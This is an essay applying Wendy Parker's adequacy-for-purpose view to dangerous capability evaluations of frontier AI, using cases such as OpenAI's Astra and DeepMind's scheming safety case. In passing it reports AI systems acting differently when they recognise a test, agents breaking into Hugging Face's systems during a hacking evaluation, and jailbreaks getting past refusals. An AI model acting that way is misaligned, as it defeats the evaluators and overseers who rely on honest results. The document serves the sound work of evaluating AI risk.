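# Judging dangerous capability evaluations by whether they are adequate for their purpose

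## Dangerous capability evaluations and the decisions that rest on them

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. Most evaluations concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, computer hacking, or automated AI research. Some developers also test whether a system can deceive its users or undermine their control over it. The systems evaluated are frontier systems, the most capable ones at a given time. The companies that build them do much of the testing, and government institutes and independent evaluators do some.

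Companies and governments use the results to decide what happens to a system. A developer can release it to everyone, add safeguards first, offer it only to vetted customers, keep it for its own staff, or stop training it. If the tests miss a capability, the public gets a dangerous tool, while a false alarm deprives people who have good uses for the system, such as those who defend computer networks.

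### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of dangerous capability evaluation is a set of questions with known answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that a person planning an attack might want. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its survey of practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), that automated tests like this are quick to run but often don't give a full picture of what a system can do.

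Agent tasks are closer to real work. The evaluator gives the system tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps. Cybench, for example, is a collection of "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a specially prepared program or machine and retrieve a hidden string of text. The hardest take people days. In a simulated network test, the evaluator builds a mock company network, gives the system access to one computer, and records how far it gets towards a target on another.

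Human uplift trials measure how much an AI system improves what people can do, rather than testing the system alone. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, novices attempt a harmless simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the system and some without, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. These trials need recruits, supervision and often a laboratory, so they take far longer to run than a question set.

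In expert red-teaming, specialists try to find the most harmful things a system can do. In 2026, OpenAI's experts set its system Astra to work on a hardened web browser, with strong built-in defences. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file.

Developers also survey their own staff. To judge whether its systems can automate AI research, Anthropic has asked researchers who use a system every day whether it could take over a junior colleague's job. Their answers draw on months of work, more than a benchmark can cover, but they are opinions from employees of the company whose product is being assessed.

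A single result is seldom conclusive, so developers base their arguments on several. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. A relative assessment compares a new system with an older one. If the new system scores consistently lower on biology tests than a system already judged safe to release, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views about what stops attackers now. If the obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the system can guide a novice through the procedures. A threat simulation runs through a large part of the attack itself, as the uplift trial above does, so it depends less on whether the experts picked the right bottleneck.

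### Thresholds, frameworks and law

A safety framework usually links these results to decisions. It is a document in which a developer says how it will identify and manage catastrophic risks. The framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or limits on release. The developer runs evaluations to find out whether a system has reached a threshold.

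Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds. A system reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if a well-funded team developing new weapons of this kind could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The third applies to systems with enough autonomy, and enough access to sensitive assets, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Because the third threshold depends on where people use a system as well as on what it can do, a test score alone could not show whether a system meets it. The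 fourth covers automated research. Hacking has no threshold of its own.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own systems at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, released that month, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

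OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a system that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In hacking, a system counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

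Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic design, with thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels.

None of this wording is easy to turn into a pass mark. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores predate the 2026 revisions, but someone still has to judge whether a given test result satisfies wording like "significantly help".

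That judgement increasingly has legal weight. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk. They can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear what would count as a breach.

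Governments also test systems themselves. The British and American AI safety institutes (both since renamed) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using Cybench, LAB-Bench (a set of practical biology questions), and tasks from the independent evaluator METR.

### One result, several decisions

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows that the same evidence can inform several decisions, each in a different way.

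In early August OpenAI had only preliminary results, which it described as strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time." That finding was weak, but it was enough to justify precautions for internal use. From August 7 OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it moved Astra's training and testing under its strictest security rules. It was already cautious because its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI systems, during a hacking evaluation. After that incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. The precautions were burdensome (OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored), but the company could reverse them if the concern proved unfounded.

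By September 1, the experts' work on the browser and similar work on an operating system had changed the conclusion from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI still planned a general release. Its case for release rested on separate tests of its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, so the case also depended on automated filters and account monitoring.

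OpenAI's third decision was who could use Astra's full hacking ability, which it limited at first to a small group of trusted testers. Some of the published hacking scores describe Astra as these testers would have it, not in the default configuration that the public would get. Those scores are the right ones for the decision about restricted access, and for general release they show what would be at stake if the safeguards failed. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

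Suppose a developer wanted to publish the weights of a system like Astra, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone could run a copy. The filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they would not protect these copies. Users could retrain a copy until it stopped refusing, and nobody could recall the weights once they were published. The evidence that supported a guarded release would then count against publication. Even the August finding, that the capability could not be ruled out, would be reason enough to withhold the weights.

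Release decisions can also depend on more than the results for one system. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused general release of new advanced systems so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

### Good enough for which decision?

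A decision-maker needs to know whether an evaluation's result is good enough for the decision at hand. People who build evaluations usually defend them as accurate or hard, which are real merits but different from being good enough for a particular decision. An accurate test has clean scoring, consistent conditions and no leaked answers. A hard test leaves room for higher scores, so it still separates good systems from better ones.

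A test's difficulty does not determine whether it is adequate for a given decision. If a small new system does worse across a range of simple question sets than an older one that proved safe without safeguards, a developer may need no further evidence to release it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hard test of whether a system can write working attacks for known flaws. That score is strong evidence of skill and ample reason to tighten security around the system, but it does not establish that Astra meets the first condition for Critical, which requires finding *unknown* flaws in many well-defended systems.

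This gap was already a public concern in early 2025, when Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for research on evaluations. It argued that plans to pause or add safeguards at certain thresholds depend on accurate measurement, and worried that the prevailing approach "isn't mature enough to play this role." It complained that existing tests were too easy and could at best rule a danger out, when decision-makers also needed tests that could rule one in. It also said that researchers understood too little about how capabilities grow and relate to one another to interpret the results with confidence, and that outside evaluators had too little access to the systems.

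Since then, it has become much easier to show that a system has a dangerous capability, at least in hacking. Open Philanthropy complained that Cybench measured only a precursor of the ability that mattered and did not test whether a system could discover serious unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts tested for that ability in 2026, and Astra succeeded. Much of this progress came from more capable systems rather than better tests, since an evaluator has less need of a clever proxy once a system can be observed doing the dangerous thing itself. Fixed tests, however, still become outdated as quickly as before. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

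Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to show with confidence that its systems fell below its threshold for automated research, and that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." Its current policy does not specify in advance which evaluations will show that a system has crossed a threshold. Citing a securities filing, Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company declared the research threshold met in November, based on what it expected from future systems rather than what it had observed in current ones.

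Access for outside assessors has improved in places. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR and three other organisations on its premises, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They assess alignment (whether a system behaves as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, so the arrangement does less to improve outside checks on dangerous capabilities.

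Climate scientists faced the same problem earlier. Every climate model is wrong in detail because it has to approximate clouds and other processes too small for it to represent, and governments must decide about sea walls and emissions before anyone can check a forecast for 2080. Philosophers of science, including Wendy Parker, therefore proposed judging a climate model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

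## What it means for an evaluation to be adequate for a purpose

### From validation to adequacy

Parker's proposal addresses a problem that arose as governments began relying on computer simulations. Scientists assessing Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a proposed burial site for nuclear waste, used models to judge whether it would stay safe over the long term. A federal appeals court had already faulted the government for setting limits on power-plant emissions with a model whose reliability it had made no effort to check. Modellers began calling their models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that no model of a natural system can be verified or validated in the usual sense of those words.

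Verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only when everything that affects the result is already specified, as in a mathematical proof. A groundwater model depends on rock properties that geologists have measured in some places and must estimate everywhere else. Successful predictions do not prove that such a model is true, because a wrong model can also match the observations if two mistaken assumptions cancel each other out, often without anyone being able to tell. Modellers also adjust their models until the output fits the data, which makes the fit weaker evidence that the model is correct. Oreskes and colleagues cited a review of five cases in which researchers compared a model's forecasts with later events, and none of the five models had predicted those events accurately.

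Oreskes and colleagues concluded that a good match can at most *confirm* a model, making it more probable, but not certain, that the model is sound. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks even this goes too far. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, because they simplified on purpose, so it makes little sense to collect evidence that the model is true. Parker suggests testing a statement about the model that could be true, for example that forecasters can use it to predict heat waves.

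Someone who thinks a good match confirms the whole model will tend to trust its other results too, including those that its simplifications distort. In *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, Parker (2017) suggested that testing statements about adequacy could help prevent this common problem, which she named "confidence creep". In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker add that even an impressive record may give little reason for confidence in a model's performance on a new task if that task depends on different physical processes or finer detail.

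### Two definitions and a scale

Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal. The final goal may be practical, but the model usually contributes by helping people find something out. In a Dutch study she discusses, the practical goal was to protect the Rhine delta from floods and secure its fresh water. The model was meant to predict roughly what different water policies would lead to by the end of the century. When someone states a purpose vaguely, the evaluator has to work out what would count as success before judging anything against it.

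Parker gives two definitions of adequacy, which apply to any tool M and purpose P:

- *Success in one instance of use.* M is adequate for P in a particular instance if and only if using M in that instance results in P.
- *Reliability across a type of use.* M is adequate for P in uses of type C if and only if someone who uses M in that way is very likely to achieve P.

Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. The developers want to predict whether the surge at certain places will exceed preset hazardous levels during a 48-hour forecast period. In the type of use considered, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center follow a particular procedure in ordinary conditions, including a working power supply and a climate like today's. The model is reliably adequate if forecasters who use it this way are very likely to predict correctly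 whether the surge will exceed those levels.

A bad surge model could give the right answer for one hurricane by luck, and it would then count as adequate under the definition for single instances. Parker doubts that luck could produce reliability across a range of uses. If a model nearly always works, some feature of it probably explains why, such as a sufficiently accurate representation of the processes that control the surge. She does not say how likely "very likely" is, because that depends partly on how much it matters to achieve the purpose.

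A developer deciding whether to release an AI system wants the right answer about that system. But nobody can know at the time of the decision whether the answer is right, so the developer has to ask how reliable the evaluation is in uses of that type. The same question applies to any policy of running a test on every new system.

Some purposes also come in degrees, and for these Parker uses the word *fitness*. She ranks the possible achievements from P_min, the least that would be acceptable, to P_max, the most that anyone wants. The higher the achievement a tool is adequate for, the fitter it is. If one geography course almost always raises students' knowledge by a small amount and another almost always by a large amount, both may be adequate, but the second is fitter. Similarly, an evaluation that can reliably estimate how much an AI system helps novices is fitter than one that can only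 detect that it helps them.

### The problem space

Whether a tool is adequate depends on the combination of its target (T), the user (U), the way of using it (W), the background circumstances (B) and the goal (P). Parker calls this combination a problem space, and an adequate tool is a solution within it.

Her examples of failure show why accuracy is not enough. A physical model for teaching may be so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it. Very accurate equations may be too complex for their users to see the explanation they contain. A computer model may include a simplification that amplifies common errors in the starting data, but would work well if scientists estimated the starting conditions by another method.

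The five dimensions limit which tools can be adequate, but they seldom leave only one. To learn whether a new drug relieves symptoms better than an old one, a scientist might test it on animals or simulate how its molecules bind. Both could be adequate, though they have almost nothing in common.

### Evidence of adequacy

An evaluator can sometimes tell from how a model is built, without running it, whether it is adequate for a purpose. Some climate models, for example, treat the ocean as a slab with no internal currents, so they are inadequate for studying how ocean circulation will change. Evidence about a model's makeup can also count in its favour. A mouse species is more likely to be adequate for a drug trial if it shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory.

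Engineers sometimes test the parts of a model separately, against requirements set in advance. They might require one part's output to be within 5% of measurements. But a large error in one part may do no harm if another part reliably offsets it.

The most straightforward evidence comes from a direct test, in which the evaluator tries the model in a sample of its intended uses. For example, she can check whether a model predicts the output of a set of wind turbines accurately enough by comparing its predictions with their actual output. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether the cases were unusually easy or hard. For many important purposes, a direct test is impossible or unacceptable. Testing a model of nuclear fallout this way would mean waiting for a breach at a reactor. A climate model may have to project the effects of several emission scenarios,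 at most one of which will occur.

An indirect test checks how the model performs in other uses. The reactor modellers could check how well their model simulates the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results would be only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor. Parker admits that it is sometimes hard to say how much success in one setting shows about another.

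Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn examined the inference from a model's fit to its adequacy in a 2017 article on climate projections. Parker reports that they treat considerations such as fit with observations and agreement with other models as premises in an argument that can make adequacy more credible but cannot prove it. She adds that they say little about how to weigh the premises. The Rhine study had the same gap. It declared its model adequate after checking the model's design, its speed, its fit with past water levels and whether experts found its responses plausible, but it did not explain why those checks were enough.

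### How judging adequacy differs from judging accuracy

An evaluator judges a model's accuracy by comparing it with the thing it represents. Parker identifies four ways in which judging adequacy differs. Most obviously, the evaluator has to consider the whole problem space, including the user's abilities and the rest of the method, and may be uncertain about both. But she can concentrate on the aspects of the target that matter for the purpose and give little weight to errors elsewhere.

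She also cannot always assess the model one piece at a time. She can check a weather model's accuracy on rainfall and wind separately, but whether an error in wind makes the model inadequate depends on the rest of the forecasting procedure. Forecasters often correct a model's output for known biases, so a biased model can still be adequate.

The possibility of compensating errors makes it harder to know what results to expect from an adequate model. An accurate climate model should match good observations of everything it represents, but a model that is adequate for predicting temperature may have either small errors throughout or large errors that cancel out. These explanations imply different results for other variables, such as cloud cover. The evaluator therefore needs a hypothesis about how the model could be adequate before she can tell whether a poor match for clouds is evidence against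 its adequacy.

Finally, the conditions of the test matter. An accurate representation should match observations wherever it is tested, but a weather model that is adequate for its intended use may do worse when forecasters give it less information about the current weather. So a result under changed conditions, good or bad, may be weak evidence of whether the model is adequate for that use.

### Applying the definitions to capability evaluations

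Parker intends her definitions to apply to tools other than scientific models, and she and others have since extended the approach. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply it to data. For example, wind reduces how much rain a gauge collects. This is a problem for a meteorologist measuring rainfall, but one who already has a good estimate of the rainfall could use the same readings to work out the wind speed. Parker, Carey and colleagues, in *An adequacy‐for‐purpose perspective for the environmental sciences*, apply the approach to datasets, methods and other research tools. They warn against using the "best available" tool for a purpose it does not suit, and against overlooking useful tools that are not state of the art. A capability evaluation is also a tool for finding something out, and it produces data, so the definitions should cover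 it.

No published work appears to apply Parker's framework by name to dangerous capability evaluations. The closest work applies her ideas to other subjects. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) adapts the framework to classify computer-science models of social problems, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses her idea of an adequate model in an account of understanding. Research on testing AI contains similar ideas. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same evaluation may mean different things depending on where people will use the system, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring tools whose scores support conclusions only under certain conditions. The application that follows is therefore new, and any faults in it should not be attributed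 to Parker.

In a capability evaluation, the evaluation is the tool and the AI system is part of the target. This is easy to confuse because engineers also call the AI system a model, and in climate science the model is the tool used to study the climate.

Suppose a developer wants to release a system without special safeguards against hacking. It first needs to show that the system would not enable a criminal group to find and exploit an unknown flaw in ordinary business software. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a task the developer could use, in which the system receives a program with a flaw and can exploit the flaw to obtain hidden information. The details in the right-hand column below are invented.

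| Parker's term | In a capability evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (M) | The tasks and the scoring rule | Fifty programs, each with one flaw and one hidden piece of information |
| Target (T) | What people could do with the AI system | Whether a criminal group could use it to find and exploit an unknown flaw in business software |
| User (U) | The people who run the evaluation and act on the result | The developer's testers and the executive who decides on release |
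| Method (W) | How the testers run the system and interpret its scores | Ten attempts per program, with standard hacking tools and a version of the system that does not refuse |
| Circumstances (B) | The conditions under which they work | Two weeks of testing, on programs too new to be in the training data |
| Goal (P) | What the result must establish for the decision | A correct answer on whether the system gives the group this ability |
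| Success in one instance | The right conclusion about this system | The testers conclude that it does not, and they are right |
| Reliability across a type of use | A high chance of the right conclusion whenever testers use the evaluation in this way | The same procedure would very likely give the right answer for other systems of this kind |
| Fitness | How demanding a version of the goal the evaluation can achieve | At the low end, a right answer for small programs; at the high end, one for large and well-defended programs |
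| Evidence from construction | Resemblance between the tasks and the real activity | The programs are as large and as messy as business software |
| Evidence from components | Proof that the parts work | The scoring program recognises every real success, and the hacking tools run |
| Direct test | A comparison with the truth in uses of the same type | The testers try the procedure on similar systems whose hacking ability has since become clear |
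| Indirect test | A comparison with the truth in other uses | The testers check whether scores predict success at finding harmless bugs |

Compensating errors can occur here too. Suppose the flaws in the fifty programs are easier to find than those in real software, so the test overstates the system's ability. Suppose also that the test allows ten attempts and criminals would make far more, so the test understates what they could achieve. For the systems tested so far, these errors might roughly cancel, and the evaluation would have a good record. They would no longer cancel if the next system gained much more from repeated attempts, and the testers would have no warning of this unless they had asked why the evaluation worked.

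Adequacy also differs from construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The fifty programs might measure skill at finding flaws very well and still be inadequate for this decision, perhaps because two weeks is too short for the testers to get the system's best performance.

### Where the comparison with climate science breaks down

Parker allows for interactions within the problem space, since the features a model needs can depend on who uses it and how. In her examples, though, testing does not change the target's behaviour, just as watching a hurricane does not change what it does. AI systems are increasingly likely to recognise that they are being tested and to act differently as a result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A capability evaluator therefore needs a further premise, that the system does as well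 in the test as it would for a real attacker, and evidence for it.

Another difference is that the people who matter most may be adversaries. Parker's user is whoever is trying to achieve the tool's purpose, which here is the evaluator. An attacker has no interest in whether the evaluation succeeds, so it is better to count the attacker as part of the target, as the table does. Unlike a storm hitting a sea wall, an attacker searches for the weakest point and can keep trying, which affects how evaluators should read a score. A system that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a low average score, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The system is therefore capable in the hands of anyone who can tolerate 100 failures and recognise a success.

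Frontier AI also changes much faster than the climate. The storm-surge model is meant for a climate like today's, which will change little during a 48-hour forecast. But a new AI system can arrive only months after the last one and fall outside the range for which an evaluation was reliable. The evaluation's earlier successes then become indirect evidence, like the reactor modellers' results from flat country. Even a system its developer leaves unchanged can become more capable as people build better tools around it.

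Evaluators of AI also have less theory to work with. Climate models rest partly on well-established physics, and an evaluator can rule out a slab-ocean model for some purposes just by knowing how oceans move. Gramelsberger and colleagues say that evaluators often use their understanding of the processes that produce a behaviour to choose measures of performance. There is no comparably settled account of which features make a hacking or biology task representative of real attacks. Evidence from construction is therefore weaker and depends more on expert opinion.

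Capability evaluators have some advantages over climate scientists, who have only one Earth and must wait decades to check a long-range projection. Evaluators can run the same AI system thousands of times and change one condition at a time, and within weeks of a release the developer can learn something about how people use it. Direct tests are therefore possible for many less dangerous abilities. For the worst outcomes, they are as undesirable as Parker's test by reactor breach, since no one should wait for an attack to find out whether an evaluation missed a system's ability to help build a biological weapon.

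Parker's definitions and her list of things to check apply well to dangerous capability evaluations, but most of the reasons climate scientists have for trusting a model do not. A developer therefore cannot justify the same confidence in an evaluation just by using the same terms.

### Can anyone establish adequacy?

The philosopher Joel Katzav raised a more general objection in a 2014 article. He argued that the standard is too demanding for climate models, because it will usually remain unclear whether they can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. He proposed that evaluators instead ask whether a model's results are *real possibilities*. A real possibility is, very roughly, something we have no good reason to think impossible.

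Parker replies that this is still a judgement of adequacy, but for an easier purpose. If nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for predicting what will happen, evaluators can ask whether it is adequate for showing what might happen. She recommends this as a general strategy, provided that the easier purpose is also of interest. Sometimes the evidence will not be good enough for any useful purpose. Parker regards that as "an unfortunate epistemic reality" rather than a fault of her view.

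Philosophers still disagree about how far climate scientists should go in replacing probabilities with possibilities. Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, accepts that using possibilities may be better in some cases, but denies that the arguments for it apply to all of climate science and says that it conflicts with methods that have worked. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, rejects this criticism and maintains that the case against probabilities still holds after recent improvements in how scientists calculate them.

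Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a similar objection for AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do. If they are right, evaluators cannot rule out a capability, just as climate modellers, in Katzav's view, cannot make precise long-term predictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a more hopeful argument by Luca Righetti that a system that fails a test of a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, though one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a system may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help a non-expert make a weapon.

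Righetti's inference from failure to safety seems sound when passing the test takes less capability than causing the harm, and when the testers have drawn out the system's best performance. For example, an attacker who needs a system that understands basic virology won't be helped by one that doesn't. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often evaluators can be confident that both conditions hold. They probably can be when a small system fails easy questions under every method they try. They have less reason for confidence when a frontier system nearly succeeds at hard tasks, because a little more effort might have changed the result.

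Parker's strategy of falling back on an easier purpose helps only if the easier purpose still supports the decision. In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which is close to saying that the capability was a real possibility. The finding supported precautions inside the company, but to release Astra without safeguards, OpenAI would have had to show that the danger was absent. A developer that cannot rule out a capability has to change its decision as well as its claim, for instance by assuming that the capability exists and basing the case for release on safeguards.

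### Accuracy and blame

Another objection is that Parker's view undervalues accuracy, because it seems to treat a model's ease of use as just as important as how well it represents the world. According to this objection, practical limits will disappear as computers improve, and the most faithful models will then serve nearly every purpose. Parker agrees that faithful models are often desirable, but replies that some limits, such as those of human understanding, will remain, and that scientists have to work with the resources they have now. A model with the wrong practical features can be as unsuitable for their purpose as one that misrepresents its target. She also points out that accurate representation can itself be the purpose, and that an evaluator may study a model's accuracy first and decide later what the model is good for.

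For capability evaluations, the reply is convincing about practical limits. A year-long laboratory trial might be the most realistic test of biological uplift and still be useless for a release planned for next month. The objection is stronger when people reuse results. A regulator or another company may later use the result of a test that a developer designed for one release decision, and nobody can tailor a test to purposes that do not exist yet. Accurate scoring and a full record of the conditions help later users judge whether the old result suits their new purpose.

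Parker also considers the objection that her view unfairly calls an excellent model inadequate when a forecaster's poor method ruins its output. She answers that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method. Likewise, if testers miss a dangerous ability because they gave an AI system broken tools, their evaluation was inadequate as they ran it. The developer should repair the tools and rerun the evaluation before paying for new tasks.

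### Who decides what is adequate?

Oreskes and colleagues had already noticed a weakness in talk of adequacy. Some scientists working on Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, meaning compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected in a note that this assumes the regulations are themselves adequate. In another note, they discussed a proposal that, when data are too uncertain to meet a model's performance criterion, the criterion be relaxed to something more plausible but still acceptable, and they asked who decides what is acceptable.

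That question falls outside Parker's framework, which takes the purpose as given. The gap is more serious for AI developers than for most climate scientists, because a developer often writes its own capability threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. If the original purpose proves too hard, the developer can follow Parker's advice and adopt an easier one. But this lowers the standard unless the decision that the evaluation informs changes too.

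The choice of purpose also involves values. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment can accommodate values by including goals traditionally placed outside science. In a capability evaluation, one such goal might be to avoid withholding a useful system because of a false alarm. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger, and that decision affects how reliable the evaluation must be.

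The people who use an evaluation to make a decision are often not the people who built it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that a separation between those who generate data and those who use them can stop adequacy for purpose from being a good standard of evaluation. The same problem can arise when a research group publishes a benchmark and a company cites the score in a release decision. The group could not have known what the company would need the score to show, and the company may not know enough about the test to tell whether it suits that purpose. They can reduce the problem if the group publishes the conditions under which it expects the test to work and the company, before looking at the score, writes down what it has to decide.

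## Stating the decision and what the evaluation must show

Nobody can judge whether an evaluation is adequate for its purpose until someone states that purpose. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore tells evaluators to begin by deciding why they are testing. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance explains that the reason for testing affects every later choice, from which tests to run to how to score and report them.

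People who decide what a score means after seeing it can usually interpret it to support the decision they already preferred. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* advises experts to agree on a capability threshold while designing the test, because a dispute at that stage does much less damage than one over the final results.

### What a purpose statement contains

A complete statement says who will decide, between which options and by when. It also identifies the version of the system, the people who might misuse it, and how long the answer has to hold. Here is an invented example:

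> The chief executive will decide by March 1 whether to release the system to everyone, offer it only to vetted security companies, or hold it back while engineers add safeguards. Testers will examine the version customers would get, with its web browser and programming tools, and a copy trained not to refuse requests. The users of concern are criminal groups with ordinary programming skills and $50,000 to spend. The answer must hold for six months, until the next round of tests.

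*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the problems six outside reviewers had when such details were missing. Google DeepMind had argued that its system Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the argument unusually explicit, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

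These gaps made it hard to say how good the evidence needed to be. A mistake about a system that a few researchers use in isolation would probably do limited damage, but the same mistake about a system with access to the code of Android or Google Search could affect billions of people.

The version matters because a developer usually has several, as OpenAI did with Astra. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a system both before and after its safeguards are in place, even if attackers seem very unlikely to get past them.

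*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for connecting tests to decisions, is stricter about the choice of version. It defines a decision as a named person or body authorizing one exact combination of AI system, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards for a limited period. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, so a change cancels only the evidence it affects. For example, giving a system a web browser might invalidate its hacking results but not its results on a closed-book virology quiz. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

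The period is easy to overlook because a test result describes the system on the day of the test. Smith's *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?* counts lead time among the factors that determine whether a climate model can support a decision. DeepMind assumed that if a system stayed below an alert level, systems developed before the next regular tests would stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities being tested, such as a system's awareness of its situation, because these also make products more useful. They wanted DeepMind to say which observations would invalidate its argument.

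Organisations that adopt AI also need to define their question. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a written brief for this purpose and illustrates it with a railway company considering software to screen job applicants. The brief records the decisions to be made, the people involved and the constraints on them. It also distinguishes between what evaluators can learn from the software's output and what they can learn only by watching people use it. Developers of frontier systems could usefully make the same distinction, since some questions about misuse cannot be answered before release.

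### From a decision to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* works through one imaginary case, from the decision to a measurable threshold. A decision-maker must choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the evaluation results for her. She is concerned only with the next year and her own jurisdiction, so if it has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can leave out attacks on them.

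She then narrows the threat to insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure they might attack. These developers can already program and know the site, so the evaluators need not test whether the system can teach programming or gather information about the target from outside. They concentrate on an ability that an insider would lack, moving from one computer to others on the network while still running malicious code. The system meets the threshold if it can write code that does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Evaluators can test the code against the security products that the infrastructure uses now or will install within the year.

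In the example, the decision determines much of what the evaluation must test. An evaluator who had started from "hacking ability" instead might have spent months on skills that an insider already has. The example's weak point is that it gives no reason for the 10% figure. A 10% success rate might deter most people if security staff would catch an insider after one failed attempt, but a much lower rate would be dangerous if nobody would notice the failures and the insider could keep trying. The purpose statement should therefore also include how many attempts the users of concern could make.

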